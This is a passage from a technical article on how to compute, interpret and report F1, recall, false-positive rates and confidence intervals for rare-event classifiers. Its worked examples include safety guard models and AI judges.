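The mean of the four F1 scores is 0.69. The F1 calculated from the mean precision (0.60) and mean recall (0.94) is 0.73. Adding up the counts across folds first gives 14 hits, 19 false alarms and 1 miss, and an F1 of 0.58. The pooled score is the lowest here because 13 of the 19 false alarms are in fold 3, which has only a quarter of the weight in either average.

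Forman and Scholz compared the methods by simulating ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases with classifiers whose true F1 they knew. Only pooling the counts gave estimates that, on average, almost exactly matched the true F1. The other methods' errors grew as positives became rarer and classifiers became weaker.

A calculation from their set-up shows why. Suppose the true precision and recall are both 0.8 and 1% of cases are positive, so each fold has one positive. In about 16% of folds, the classifier misses the positive and flags nothing else, which leaves precision undefined. If the researcher scores these folds as 0, the average F1 is about 0.75 instead of 0.80. If the researcher skips them, it is about 0.90, because the skipped folds are all failures. Scoring them as 0 also penalises classifiers that sometimes flag nothing, and so favours ones that raise more false alarms.

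A pooled score does not show how much the folds differ. In the example above, readers would not learn from it that most of the false alarms came from one fold. Publishing the counts for each fold solves this problem.

Forman and Scholz recommend pooling counts for F1 but averaging AUROC over folds. Each fold has its own classifier, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another, so ranking all the cases in a single list can mix up positives and negatives that each classifier had separated well. In one example, the mean AUROC over four folds was 0.92, but the AUROC of the merged list was 0.80. WEKA, a widely used machine-learning program, treated the two measures alike in version 3.6.1. One of its interfaces pooled both by default, and another averaged both.

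### Folds without positives

When positives are rare, some folds may contain none. If researchers assign 20 positives to ten folds at random, the chance that at least one fold gets none is about 79%. With 50 positives, it is about 5%. Stratified cross-validation, which spreads the positives evenly, prevents this if there are at least as many positives as folds. But when cases can have several labels, balancing every label at once is rarely possible.

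Suppose that in each of the first four of five folds, a classifier finds both positives and raises one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.80. The fifth fold has no positives, so its F1 is undefined (0/0) if the classifier flags nothing and 0 if it raises a false alarm.

| In the fifth fold | Mean F1, 0/0 counted as 0 | Mean F1, 0/0 counted as 1 | Mean F1, 0/0 left out | Pooled counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
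| No false alarms | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One false alarm | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

F1 is 0/0 when a test fold has no positives and the classifier predicts none. If 0/0 is counted as 0, this perfect fold gets the same score as a fold with no positives and some false alarms. If it is counted as 1, a single false alarm in such a fold lowers the average over five folds by 0.20, but lowers the pooled F1 by only 0.04.

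How often F1 is undefined depends on the formula. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, counted the possible confusion matrices for a given number of cases. For 10 cases there are 286. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is undefined for the 66 with no true positives, while 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) is undefined for only one.

The current version of *f1_score* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, returns 0 with a warning when a class has no hits, misses or false alarms. Users can change this value to 1 or leave such classes out of the average. An older version of the function's documentation page gives a broader rule, under which F1 is 0 by default whenever precision or recall is undefined. A still earlier release used the weighted average by default when there were several classes.

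Yardstick follows another rule. In a test file published by the R Project (2026), three cases have true classes a, b and b, and the predicted classes are a, b and c. Yardstick leaves out class c, which has no true cases, and returns a macro F1 of 5/6. Scikit-learn's current rule gives class c an F1 of 0 because that class has a false alarm, so the macro F1 is 5/9.

The same difference can arise when a language model gives an answer outside the list of classes. By default, scikit-learn takes the classes from both the true labels and the predictions. If one of Finley's 2,803 forecasts had read "unclear", scikit-learn would have added a third class with an F1 of 0, and his macro F1 would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.45. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports counting each answer that its program cannot read as a false positive and a false negative for every class. This is harsher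 than counting it as a random wrong answer, which would add one false positive to one class and one false negative to another, although the paper calls the two equivalent.

### What a paper must state

For a reader to reproduce an F1 score, a paper has to give:

- the positive class, or the full list of classes in the average and any that the researchers left out;
- the averaging rule, with a formula if it is macro F1;
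- the value used for 0/0, and the treatment of answers outside the list;
- for cross-validation, whether the folds were stratified and whether the researchers pooled the counts or averaged the scores;
- the software, its version and any options changed from the defaults.

Some recent papers do state these rules. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), a test of AI agents that follow patients over time, adds up the counts within each patient's case, calculates F1 for each case and averages the scores over 40 cases. A case scores 1 if the correct answer and the agent's answer are both empty throughout and all the agent's submissions were valid. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a different score, which is also undefined when a class is missing, and gives this as its reason for pooling the test counts.

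Readers also need to know the averaging rule to check a paper's arithmetic. Baygin and colleagues ran a program that tests whether reported scores could come from the same confusion matrix. One set of scores was consistent if they were averages over folds, but inconsistent if they came from one pooled test set. Publishing the confusion matrix for each fold avoids most of these problems, because readers can then calculate whichever F1 they need.

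## Testing on few positives and projecting to real use

Finley's table covers 2,803 occasions, but his recall depends only on the 51 that had tornadoes. Adding thousands of occasions without tornadoes would have left his recall just as uncertain. Testers can solve this by collecting extra positives, but the test set then has a higher share of positives than real use does.

### Intervals for recall

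Suppose that a forecaster's true recall is *R*. In a sample of *n* tornadoes, the observed recall *r* varies around *R* with a standard error of √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*). The Wilson interval contains every *R* for which the observed recall is within *z* = 1.96 standard errors. Solving for *R* gives its two ends:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value. For Finley's 28 hits in 51 tornadoes, the interval is 0.41 to 0.68, so he may have been missing anywhere from about a third to well over half of all tornadoes. The interval for his false-positive rate is much narrower, 2.1% to 3.3%, because it is based on 2,752 occasions without a tornado.

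Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. Baygin and colleagues calculate that for an observed rate of 0.95, an interval of about ±0.02 takes 480 cases and one of ±0.01 takes 1,840. For recall, all of these cases must be positives. If one case in 1,000 is positive, a random sample would need about 480,000 cases to include 480 positives.

A large test set can still contain too few positives to measure recall precisely. Altman's 6,713 test recordings included only 14 positives, of which the system found 8, so the 95% Wilson interval for its recall is 0.33 to 0.79.

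### When a test shows no errors

A classifier that catches every positive in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses among *n* positives is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. A higher miss rate would probably have produced at least one miss, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound. If Finley had caught all 51 tornadoes, his true miss rate could still have been almost 6%. Showing that a miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 positives without a miss.

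The same bound applies to false alarms. If a guard model flags none of 1,000 harmless messages, its false-positive rate could still be 0.3%. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, that rate would produce about three false alarms for every harmful message.

### Intervals for F1

The Wilson formula is for proportions, and F1 is not one. Baygin and colleagues recommend the bootstrap instead. For Finley's forecasts, the analyst draws 2,803 occasions at random from the original 2,803, with replacement, so some occasions appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then calculates F1 for this sample, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of scores, which is about 0.27 to 0.47.

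Because F∗ (Gilbert's ratio) is a proportion, you can also compute a Wilson interval for it and convert both ends with F1 = 2F∗/(1 + F∗), which is quicker than bootstrapping. Finley's F∗ of 28/123 has a Wilson interval of 0.16 to 0.31. This converts to an F1 interval of 0.28 to 0.47, almost the same as the bootstrap interval.

An analyst comparing two classifiers on one test set should calculate both scores on each new sample and look at the difference. Difficult cases often lower both scores, so the difference is usually less uncertain than two separate intervals suggest.

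The bootstrap can only reuse errors the classifier made in the test. If the classifier missed no positives, recall is 1 in every new sample and the interval has zero width. The 3/*n* bound is a better guide in that case.

### Clustered cases

These intervals assume that the cases are independent. Finley's were not, because one storm system can threaten several districts on the same afternoon, and one misread map can cause several errors. Repeated recordings of one patient are not independent either, nor are prompts that a tester wrote from one template.

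Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, simulated test sets with 50 to 200 groups of 100 to 300 cases each. When all the cases in a group were strongly correlated and 20% of cases were positive, the usual 95% interval for F1 contained the true value only about 25% of the time. Their method adds up the results within each group and estimates the uncertainty from the differences between groups. Its intervals contained the true value 92% to 94% of the time.

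They also tested a model that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors, using data from 25 people. Its macro F1 was 0.774, and they wanted to know whether its true score was above a target of 0.755. Treating every sensor reading as independent gave an interval of 0.765 to 0.782, which suggests that it was. Treating each person as a group gave an interval of 0.734 to 0.814, which includes scores below the target, so the result is inconclusive.

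The bootstrap can account for grouped cases if the analyst draws whole groups instead of single cases. Baygin and colleagues did this for an invented dataset with 700 segments from 10 participants, and the interval around the accuracy of 0.857 widened from 0.829–0.881 to 0.677–0.916.

Neither method can make up for a lack of independent positives. When Hong and colleagues lowered the share of positives to 1% and kept the strong correlation, even their own intervals for F1 contained the true value only 41% of the time with 25 groups and 80% with 200. This is probably because most of the positives were in a few groups, so the test had far fewer independent positives than it seemed to.

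### From an enriched test set to real use

Because random samples of rare events contain so few positives, testers often build an enriched test set, in which positives are deliberately more common than in real use. This makes recall more certain without changing its expected value, as long as the extra positives are typical. But precision, F1 and accuracy from an enriched set apply only to its own mix of cases. To project them to real use, a tester can reweight the results:

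1. Measure recall and the false-positive rate on the test set.
2. Choose the prevalence expected in real use and a convenient number of cases, such as a million.
3. Split these cases into positives and negatives.
4. Multiply the positives by recall to get TP, and the negatives by the false-positive rate to get FP. The remaining positives are FN and the remaining negatives are TN.
5. Calculate precision, F1 or accuracy from the four projected counts.

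The projected F1 is the calibrated F1 described earlier, with the expected real prevalence as the reference.

Suppose a service receives one million messages, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its guard model has a recall of 87.85% and a false-positive rate of 5.19%, the rates that Islam and colleagues measured for ARBITER on ToxicChat. The projected counts, rounded, are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
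|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |
| **Harmless** | 51,800 | 947,200 | 999,000 |

Precision falls from 56% on ToxicChat to 1.7%, so about 59 of every 60 flagged messages are harmless. F1 falls from 0.688 to 0.033, while accuracy rises slightly, from 94.3% to 94.8%. A program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

Odds give another way to calculate precision. A flag multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by recall divided by the false-positive rate. Here that ratio is 17, so the odds rise from 1:999 to about 17:999. This is a large increase, but a flagged message is still unlikely to be harmful.

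For half of the alarms to be right, false alarms can't outnumber hits. That would require a false-positive rate of 878.5/999,000, or about 0.09%, which is 1/59 of the measured rate. Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 1,000 harmful messages would raise precision only to 1.9%.

Measuring such a low false-positive rate takes many negatives. Suppose another guard model has the same recall and flags 5 of 5,000 harmless test messages. Its measured false-positive rate is 0.1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.04% to 0.23%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, its precision could be anywhere from 27% to 67%, even if its recall were known exactly.

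### When the error rates change

The projection assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in real use as in the test. Baygin and colleagues warn that the scores within each class rarely stay fixed when prevalence changes, because the kinds of cases often change too.

The negatives in real use may be harder or easier to classify than those in the test set. The same version of ARBITER wrongly flagged 38.45% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0. At that rate, the million messages would produce about 384,000 false alarms instead of 51,800. The choice of test set therefore affects this estimate far more than the sampling error within either set.

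Test sets like WildGuardMix also include harmless look-alikes of harmful messages. Suppose these make up half of the harmless test messages, and the guard model flags 10% of them and 0.4% of the ordinary ones. Its false-positive rate in the test is then 5.2%. If look-alikes make up only 1% of harmless messages in real use, the rate falls to about 0.5%. When 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, this gives a precision of 15%, compared with 1.7% at the test's false-positive rate. Reporting the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless message lets readers calculate the overall rate for their own mix.

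The positives can change as well. The version of ARBITER that Islam and colleagues trained on ToxicChat missed 9.7% of the harmful prompts in that dataset but 36.3% of those in WildGuardMix. Recall will look too high if testers collect positives that are easy to find, such as messages that users reported or that a similar classifier flagged. People who want to get harmful messages past a filter will change how they write them.

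A service can check part of the projection without labels. When harmful messages are very rare, the share of messages the guard model flags nearly equals its false-positive rate. In the example, it should flag about 5.3% of messages. If it flags only 0.6%, the harmless messages in the test were harder to classify than real ones. People can then label a random sample of flagged messages to measure precision directly. Recall is much harder to check, because only about 1 in 7,800 unflagged messages is harmful.

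### Sampling to find the real prevalence

The projection also requires the real prevalence, which takes a lot of labeling to measure by random sampling. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, people would have to label about 15,000 messages to get an interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.15%.

A service can reduce this work by sampling likely positives more often and correcting for it afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Existing safety models give each item a risk score. The system then samples items with probability roughly proportional to views times risk score, and a language model labels them.

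Each item in the sample gets a weight equal to its views divided by its probability of selection. Views cancel out, so the weight is roughly one over the risk score. The estimated prevalence is the total weight of the violating items divided by the total weight of all sampled items. A poor risk score makes the estimate less certain but does not bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection. To ensure this, the system adds a small constant to every score and gives items without a score a typical one.

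In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11.4 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Dobi and colleagues do not publish the prevalence of the violations.

Suppose people label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged messages from the million. They can expect to find about 17 harmful messages among the flagged ones and usually none among the unflagged. Without weights, the estimated prevalence would be 0.84%, more than eight times the true value. With weights, each flagged message in the sample stands for 53 messages and each unflagged one for 947. The estimate is then correct on average, but finding a single harmful message among the unflagged ones would roughly double it. In Dobi and colleagues' work, too, a few items with large weights can strongly affect a day's estimate.

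They monitor this with an effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. This formula can be too pessimistic for rare events. In the example, it counts the 2,000 labels as equivalent to about 1,100 random ones, but it would take 6,200 random labels to get the same standard error. The formula uses only the weights, so it does not account for most of the harmful messages being in the heavily sampled group.

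### Correcting a rate measured by a judge

A language model can label far more cases than people can, but its errors distort the measured rate. As the section on AI judges explained, a judge with recall *R* and false-positive rate *f* turns a true rate *x* into a measured rate *y* = *f* + (*R* − *f*)*x*. Rogan and Gladen solved this for *x* in 1978, for medical screening tests:

*x* = (*y* − *f*) / (*R* − *f*)

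Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for AI judges. They show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *R*) and too low when it is above. For a judge with ARBITER's error rates on ToxicChat, this threshold is 30%, so the uncorrected rate would be too high for any rare behaviour.

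Suppose the service uses its guard model as the judge, and the model flags 5.27% of messages. If the service knows both error rates exactly, the correction returns the true rate, 0.1%. But if it had estimated the false-positive rate as 5.0% instead of 5.19%, the corrected rate would be 0.33%, more than three times too high. An estimate of 5.4% would give −0.15%, which is impossible. Errors of this size are normal even with 5,000 labelled harmless messages, which would give a 95% interval of about 4.6% to 5.8% for the false-positive rate. The correction is unstable here because the true rate is far below the false-positive rate, so *y* − *f* is a small difference between two larger numbers.

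Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate shows which labels help. With *n* cases that only the judge has labelled, and *m*₁ positives and *m*₀ negatives that people have also labelled, the variance is about:

[*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *x*²*R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] / (*R* − *f*)²

When *x* is small, the term with *m*₁ almost disappears, so a tester who wants to correct a rare rate mostly needs more negatives, although measuring recall requires more positives. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a few cases of each class first and then using the estimated error rates to divide the remaining labels between the classes.

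*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. Its classifier judged 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 others. The study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below 3.2%, the estimated false-positive rate. But three errors are too few to estimate this rate precisely, and its Wilson interval is 1.1% to 9.0%. A measured rate of 5% would give a corrected rate of 2.1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 4.5%. The study accounts for this uncertainty in its intervals by simulating new values of both error rates.

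A judge with low recall causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines automatic checks on AI agents that carry out transactions, and puts the judge's recall at about 0.2. If such a judge raised no false alarms and reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate would be 29% to 56% across the range of recalls the study considers. The study calls this calculation an illustration because it measured recall for patterns of defects, not single turns of a conversation.

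If recall is known, a measured rate near zero still limits how high the true rate could be, although the study concludes that it gives no information about the true rate. With a recall of 0.2, no flags among 1,000 cases would put the true rate below about 1.5%, which is 3/*n* divided by recall. But a judge may miss one particular kind of defect entirely, and no number of unflagged cases would reveal that.

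A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it assesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' exam answers as correct or incorrect. In biology, one judge's J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could make the better model look clearly worse. In a simulation with a similar gap in J, this shared correction gave worse comparisons than the uncorrected scores.

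Fiedler got more reliable results from prediction-powered inference. This method takes the rate people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's rate on all the outputs and its rate on that sample. It doesn't assume the judge has the same error rates for every model, but it needs labels for each model. Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different mix of cases from the full set of outputs. An enriched sample would therefore bias it, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction still works as long as the error rates within each class are the same in the sample as in the full set.

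When events are rare, a judge that raises many false alarms doesn't help either method much. The next table shows roughly how many human labels the service would need to estimate a true rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points.

| Use of the guard model | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Not used; people label a random sample | 15,400 |
| As a judge, with the Rogan–Gladen correction | 1,100,000 |
| As a judge, with prediction-powered inference | 15,100 |
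| To divide messages into flagged and unflagged before sampling | 4,700 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs so many labels because the service has to know the false-positive rate to within about 0.04 percentage points. The guard model is more useful for choosing which messages people should label. But the figure of 4,700 is optimistic, because it includes only about 2,900 unflagged messages. Roughly seven in ten samples of that size would contain none of the harmful messages that the guard model missed, so their estimates would be too low.

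## What evaluations report and what they should report

To estimate from test results how well a classifier will perform in real use, readers need its recall, its false-positive rate and the expected prevalence of the event. Many papers leave out at least one of these. Readers can often calculate the missing figures from the published ones, and the results sometimes undermine a paper's conclusion.

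### Six medical papers, recalculated

Lavazza and Morasca (2023), in *Common Problems With the Usage of F-Measure and Accuracy Metrics*, recalculated the results of six medical papers. They chose papers that used F1 or accuracy and reported enough other figures to recover the confusion matrix, so the sample is not random and cannot show how common the problems are. They took each matrix from the paper or rebuilt it, and for five of the papers they also calculated the MCC, which they trust more than F1.

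Two of the papers held up well, one on finding spinal cord injuries in medical records and one on stool tests for a stomach bacterium. A third, on recognising newborns with breathing trouble by their cries, reported that adding melody and rhythm to the sound features improved the F-score by 10.3%. The MCC rose only from 0.48 to 0.50, because the classifier found more sick infants but also raised more false alarms.

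The clearest reversal was in a paper on detecting COVID-19 from coughs. The paper compared accuracy across studies and reported that its framework had an advantage over all conventional methods. Its best method had an MCC of 0.89. Lavazza and Morasca rebuilt the results of an earlier study that used the same collection of recordings and found that the earlier study's best model had a slightly higher MCC.

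Despite this reversal, either study could have had the better method. The matrices also showed that 88.7% of the test cases were positive in the newer study and about 50% in the earlier one. Lavazza and Morasca rightly doubt the accuracy comparison for this reason, but the MCC changes with prevalence too. At 88.7% positives, a classifier with a recall and specificity of 97.5% has an MCC of 0.89, and so does one with a recall of 99% and a specificity of 88%. At 50% positives, the first has an MCC of 0.95 and the second has an MCC of 0.88.

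Lavazza and Morasca cite Yao and Shepperd's review of 38 studies on predicting software defects, which found that about 22% of the results would reverse if the MCC replaced F1. Hand and colleagues cite Jamain's meta-analysis, in which 97% of published performance results were error rates (one minus accuracy). Nobody seems to know how often these choices of metric lead to wrong conclusions. Baygin and colleagues designed an audit of the literature but did not carry it out.

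Researchers still report F1 or accuracy partly because they want to compare their results with earlier papers that used those scores. Publishing the confusion matrix removes this reason, because later researchers can calculate either score from it.

### How to rebuild a confusion matrix

Once the class sizes are known, a confusion matrix has only two free numbers, as Hand and colleagues point out. The number of hits determines the number of misses, and the number of false alarms determines the number of correct rejections. Prevalence, precision and recall are therefore enough to rebuild it. As shares of all cases:

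TP = prevalence × recall

FN = prevalence × (1 − recall)

FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision

TN = 1 − TP − FN − FP

Finley's forecasts had a prevalence of 0.0182, a recall of 0.549 and a precision of 0.280. These three figures give the shares of hits (0.010), misses (0.008), false alarms (0.026) and correct rejections (0.956). Multiplying the unrounded shares by the 2,803 forecasts gives the original counts of 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct rejections.

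If a paper gives accuracy instead of prevalence, readers can use a formula from Lavazza and Morasca:

TP = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − precision)/precision + (1 − recall)/recall)

Dividing the share of cases a classifier got wrong by its number of errors per hit gives its hits as a share of all cases. Finley was wrong in 3.4% of cases and made 3.39 errors per hit, so his hits were 1.0% of all cases.

F1 cannot replace accuracy in this calculation because it contains no information beyond precision and recall. Rounding can also make the result imprecise. If Finley had reported his accuracy as 97%, the formula would give anywhere from 21 to 29 hits. When recall and specificity are almost equal, accuracy is nearly the same at every prevalence, so it provides little information about prevalence.

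Rebuilt matrices can show that a comparison was unfair. One of the six medical papers compared 20 methods for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The implied share of positives ranged from 43.5% to 72.9%. Lavazza and Morasca consider this range too wide to be explained by rounding. If they are right, the methods were not all tested on the same images.

### Scores that cannot all be true

A reader who knows the class sizes can also test whether a set of scores is possible. *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes a Python package that does this. In its example, a paper reports an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894 on 100 positives and 1,000 negatives. The recall means 81 hits and 19 misses. The accuracy means 931 correct answers, so 850 are true negatives and the other 150 negatives are false alarms. These counts give an F1 of 162/331, or 0.4894, which matches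 the reported score. If two digits had been swapped and the F1 printed as 0.4984, no whole-number counts would match all three scores.

The method comes from Fazekas and Kovács's *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) and covers 20 scores. A failed test proves that either the scores or the reader's assumptions about the experiment are wrong. For example, the reader may have assumed one pooled test set when the scores were averages over folds. A passed test proves much less, because wrong scores can still be mathematically possible. Baygin and colleagues add that some reports contain too little information to judge either way, and they classify these separately from the inconsistent ones.

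The tests for averages over folds cover only accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy. F1 is probably missing because it is not a simple sum of hits and correct rejections, even when the class sizes are known. An average F1 over folds is therefore harder to check as well as to interpret.

Lavazza and Morasca found impossible scores in a paper on predicting chronic kidney disease. For k-nearest neighbours, the paper reports an accuracy of 0.5317, a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9705. A recall of 1 means there were no misses, so all the errors must be false alarms, which would make up 47% of all cases. Precision could then be at most 0.53. Several other rows in the paper have the same problem.

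The kidney paper judged methods by accuracy and concluded that k-nearest neighbours did not give suitable results. Lavazza and Morasca note that k-nearest neighbours would have ranked first by F1, with 0.985 against 0.983 for the method the paper chose. But a precision of 0.9705 and a recall of 1 give an F1 of 0.985, so that ranking seems to rest on the impossible scores.

### What guard-model papers disclose

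Three recent papers on guard models report only F1 in their main tables of safety judgements. Islam and colleagues put precision, recall, false-positive rates and miss rates for ARBITER in an appendix. Their follow-up, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), also leaves the extended results to an appendix. Neither main table shows what share of each test set is harmful, so readers cannot see that ToxicChat has far fewer positives than the other two test sets.

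Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, report the share of each class. They tested 18 guard models on prompts, AI models' reasoning before answering, and the final answers. They also define the false-positive and miss rates and explain why each matters to users, but they call F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness" and use it for the main comparison.

Knowing the share of harmful prompts makes these F1 scores easier to judge. About 57% of the prompts are harmful, so a program that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 0.73, higher than the scores of six of the 18 models. Some of the six might still suit an operator who wants very few false alarms, but the operator would need their false-positive rates to tell.

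Wu and colleagues conclude that harmful reasoning is harder to recognise than harmful prompts, because most models had a lower F1 on it. But only 46% of the reasoning samples are harmful, a smaller share than among the prompts, and this lowers F1 even if a model's error rates stay the same. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 0.883 on prompts and 0.843 on reasoning. If its recall on prompts was 0.90, its false-positive rate was about 18%, and the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.850 on reasoning. Prevalence could then explain most of the drop. PolyGuard-8B fell from 0.912 to 0.826, and under the same assumption prevalence explains only about 2 of those 9 points. The conclusion is probably right for many of the models, but F1 exaggerates the difference. The comparison between reasoning and final answers is safer, since 45% of the answers are harmful.

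Rebuilding the matrices also provides false-positive rates that are missing from one of ARBITER's tests, XSTest. This test contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, many of which use alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Islam and colleagues call the false-positive rate particularly relevant for this test, but they report it only for ARBITER. For the five other models, they copied precision, recall and F1 from another paper. The last two columns of the next table are calculated for those five models from precision and recall, assuming that each model was tested on the full set.

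| Guard model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 80.0% | 95.2% | 0.870 | 8 | 3.2% |
| RLShield (Llama-3.1-8B) | 91.0% | 95.3% | 0.931 | 9 | 3.6% |
| **ARBITER** | 97.0% | 94.2% | 0.956 | 12 | 4.8% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 77.5% | 90.1% | 0.833 | 17 | 6.8% |
| GradSafe (Llama-3.1-8B) | 93.5% | 88.6% | 0.910 | 24 | 9.6% |
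| RLShield (Llama-2-7B) | 96.5% | 86.9% | 0.915 | 29 | 11.6% |

All six rows fit whole numbers of prompts, which supports the assumption. ARBITER has the highest F1, but two models flagged fewer harmless prompts. The differences are small, and the 95% interval for ARBITER's false-alarm rate runs from 3% to 8%. ARBITER also caught 12 more harmful prompts than the better RLShield model and raised 3 more false alarms, so most operators would still prefer it. But its advantage is in recall, and the test was meant to measure false alarms.

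### Where the guidance conflicts

Several guides tell researchers what to report. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the published version of Van Calster and colleagues' study, lists four essentials for medical models:

- the AUROC;
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies;
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
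- a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition.

*Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), technical specification 4213 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers machine learning more generally. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text under the same title in 2023. Under the specification, researchers should not use accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced. They should report the size and composition of the test data, how they established the correct labels and how reliable those labels are. They should also report the numbers of correct and incorrect classifications at "representative operating points", meaning thresholds that people might use.

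A full international standard, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), is due to replace the specification and will cover more than classification. ISO and IEC registered the draft on May 29, 2026, and their catalogue lists it in the enquiry phase, when member bodies vote and comment on a draft.

Baygin and colleagues point to two further guides. Metrics Reloaded helps researchers match measures to problems in image analysis, and TRIPOD+AI specifies what a paper on a prediction model must report. They link their own 13-item checklist to 15 worked scenarios, which show how the same predictions can produce different scores when the class mix, threshold, averaging rule, unit of evaluation or software changes. Readers can repeat every calculation from the published inputs.

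The recommendations conflict most over AUROC. It is first on the medical list, but the ISO/IEC specification calls it poorly suited to imbalanced data because it does not account for the proportion of false positives and true positives. The specification recommends the area under the precision-recall curve instead. As the section on curves explained, this limitation of AUROC is a reason to also report precision, but it doesn't prove that AUROC misleads. Either way, users need the counts at their own threshold.

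The medical list includes no such counts. Van Calster and colleagues wrote it for models that give a doctor a probability. ARBITER outputs "safe" or "unsafe", so its developers would have to extract probabilities from the model to draw a calibration plot. For classifiers that output only labels, the confusion matrix is the essential item to report.

Under the ISO/IEC specification, test data should represent the intended use. If this applies to the mix of classes, it rules out test sets enriched with rare events. A more sensible reading is that the cases within each class should be representative, with results reweighted to the class proportions expected in use.

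The guides also disagree about F1. The specification includes it without a warning about prevalence and suggests changing β when one kind of error matters more, but this does not give false alarms a fixed weight. Van Calster and colleagues found that F1 was the only measure that met neither of their two criteria. A sensible compromise is to report F1 for comparison with earlier work on the same test set, but always alongside other measures.

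### A minimum report

A report on a classifier for rare events should contain at least these items:

1. The number of positives and negatives in the test set, and the prevalence expected in use. Accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on the mix of classes, and readers need both figures to tell whether the test resembles their own setting.
2. The full confusion matrix at a stated threshold. Readers can calculate every single-threshold measure from it, including those the researchers did not choose. If users can move the threshold, two or three matrices are better than one.
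3. Accuracy beside the majority-class baseline. An accuracy of 94% is impressive if the baseline is 50%, but not if it is 93%.
4. Recall and the false-positive rate, with intervals. These rates carry over to a different mix of similar cases, and the intervals show whether the test had enough positives.
5. Precision at the expected prevalence. Hand and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector with 99% recall and 99% specificity. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the payments it flags are honest.
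6. F1, if the researchers use it, with the positive class and the averaging rule. Without these, readers cannot tell what the score measures.
7. How the researchers chose the threshold, and on which data. Choosing it on the test set makes the results look too good, and tuning it for F1 sets a price on false alarms that may not suit the user.

Researchers should also report the source and reliability of the labels, in line with the ISO/IEC specification, because every other item depends on the labels being correct.

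The next table gives the seven items for the version of ARBITER that Islam and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat. They published rates rather than counts, but the ToxicChat test set has 5,083 prompts, and only one set of counts with that total reproduces all the rates.

| Item | ARBITER on ToxicChat |
|---|---|
| Test set | 362 harmful and 4,721 harmless prompts, a prevalence of 7.1% |
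| Prevalence in use | about 7% for a public chatbot demo; 0.1% for the message service in the previous section |
| Confusion matrix | 318 TP, 245 FP, 44 FN, 4,476 TN |
| Accuracy | 94.3%; flagging nothing would score 92.9% |
| Recall | 87.8% (95% interval 84% to 91%) |
| False-positive rate | 5.2% (95% interval 4.6% to 5.9%) |
| Precision | 56% at a prevalence of 7.1%, 15% at 1%, 1.7% at 0.1% |
| F1 | 0.69 for the harmful class (95% interval 0.65 to 0.72); flagging everything would score 0.13 |
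| Threshold | none stated; the model writes "safe" or "unsafe" |

The intervals treat the prompts as independent, so they are too narrow if some users sent many similar prompts. Even so, they are wider than the variation Islam and colleagues report, which is a standard deviation of 0.8 points in the model's F1 on ToxicChat across three training runs. That figure leaves out the uncertainty from having only 362 harmful prompts, which is about twice as large, with a standard error of 1.7 points.

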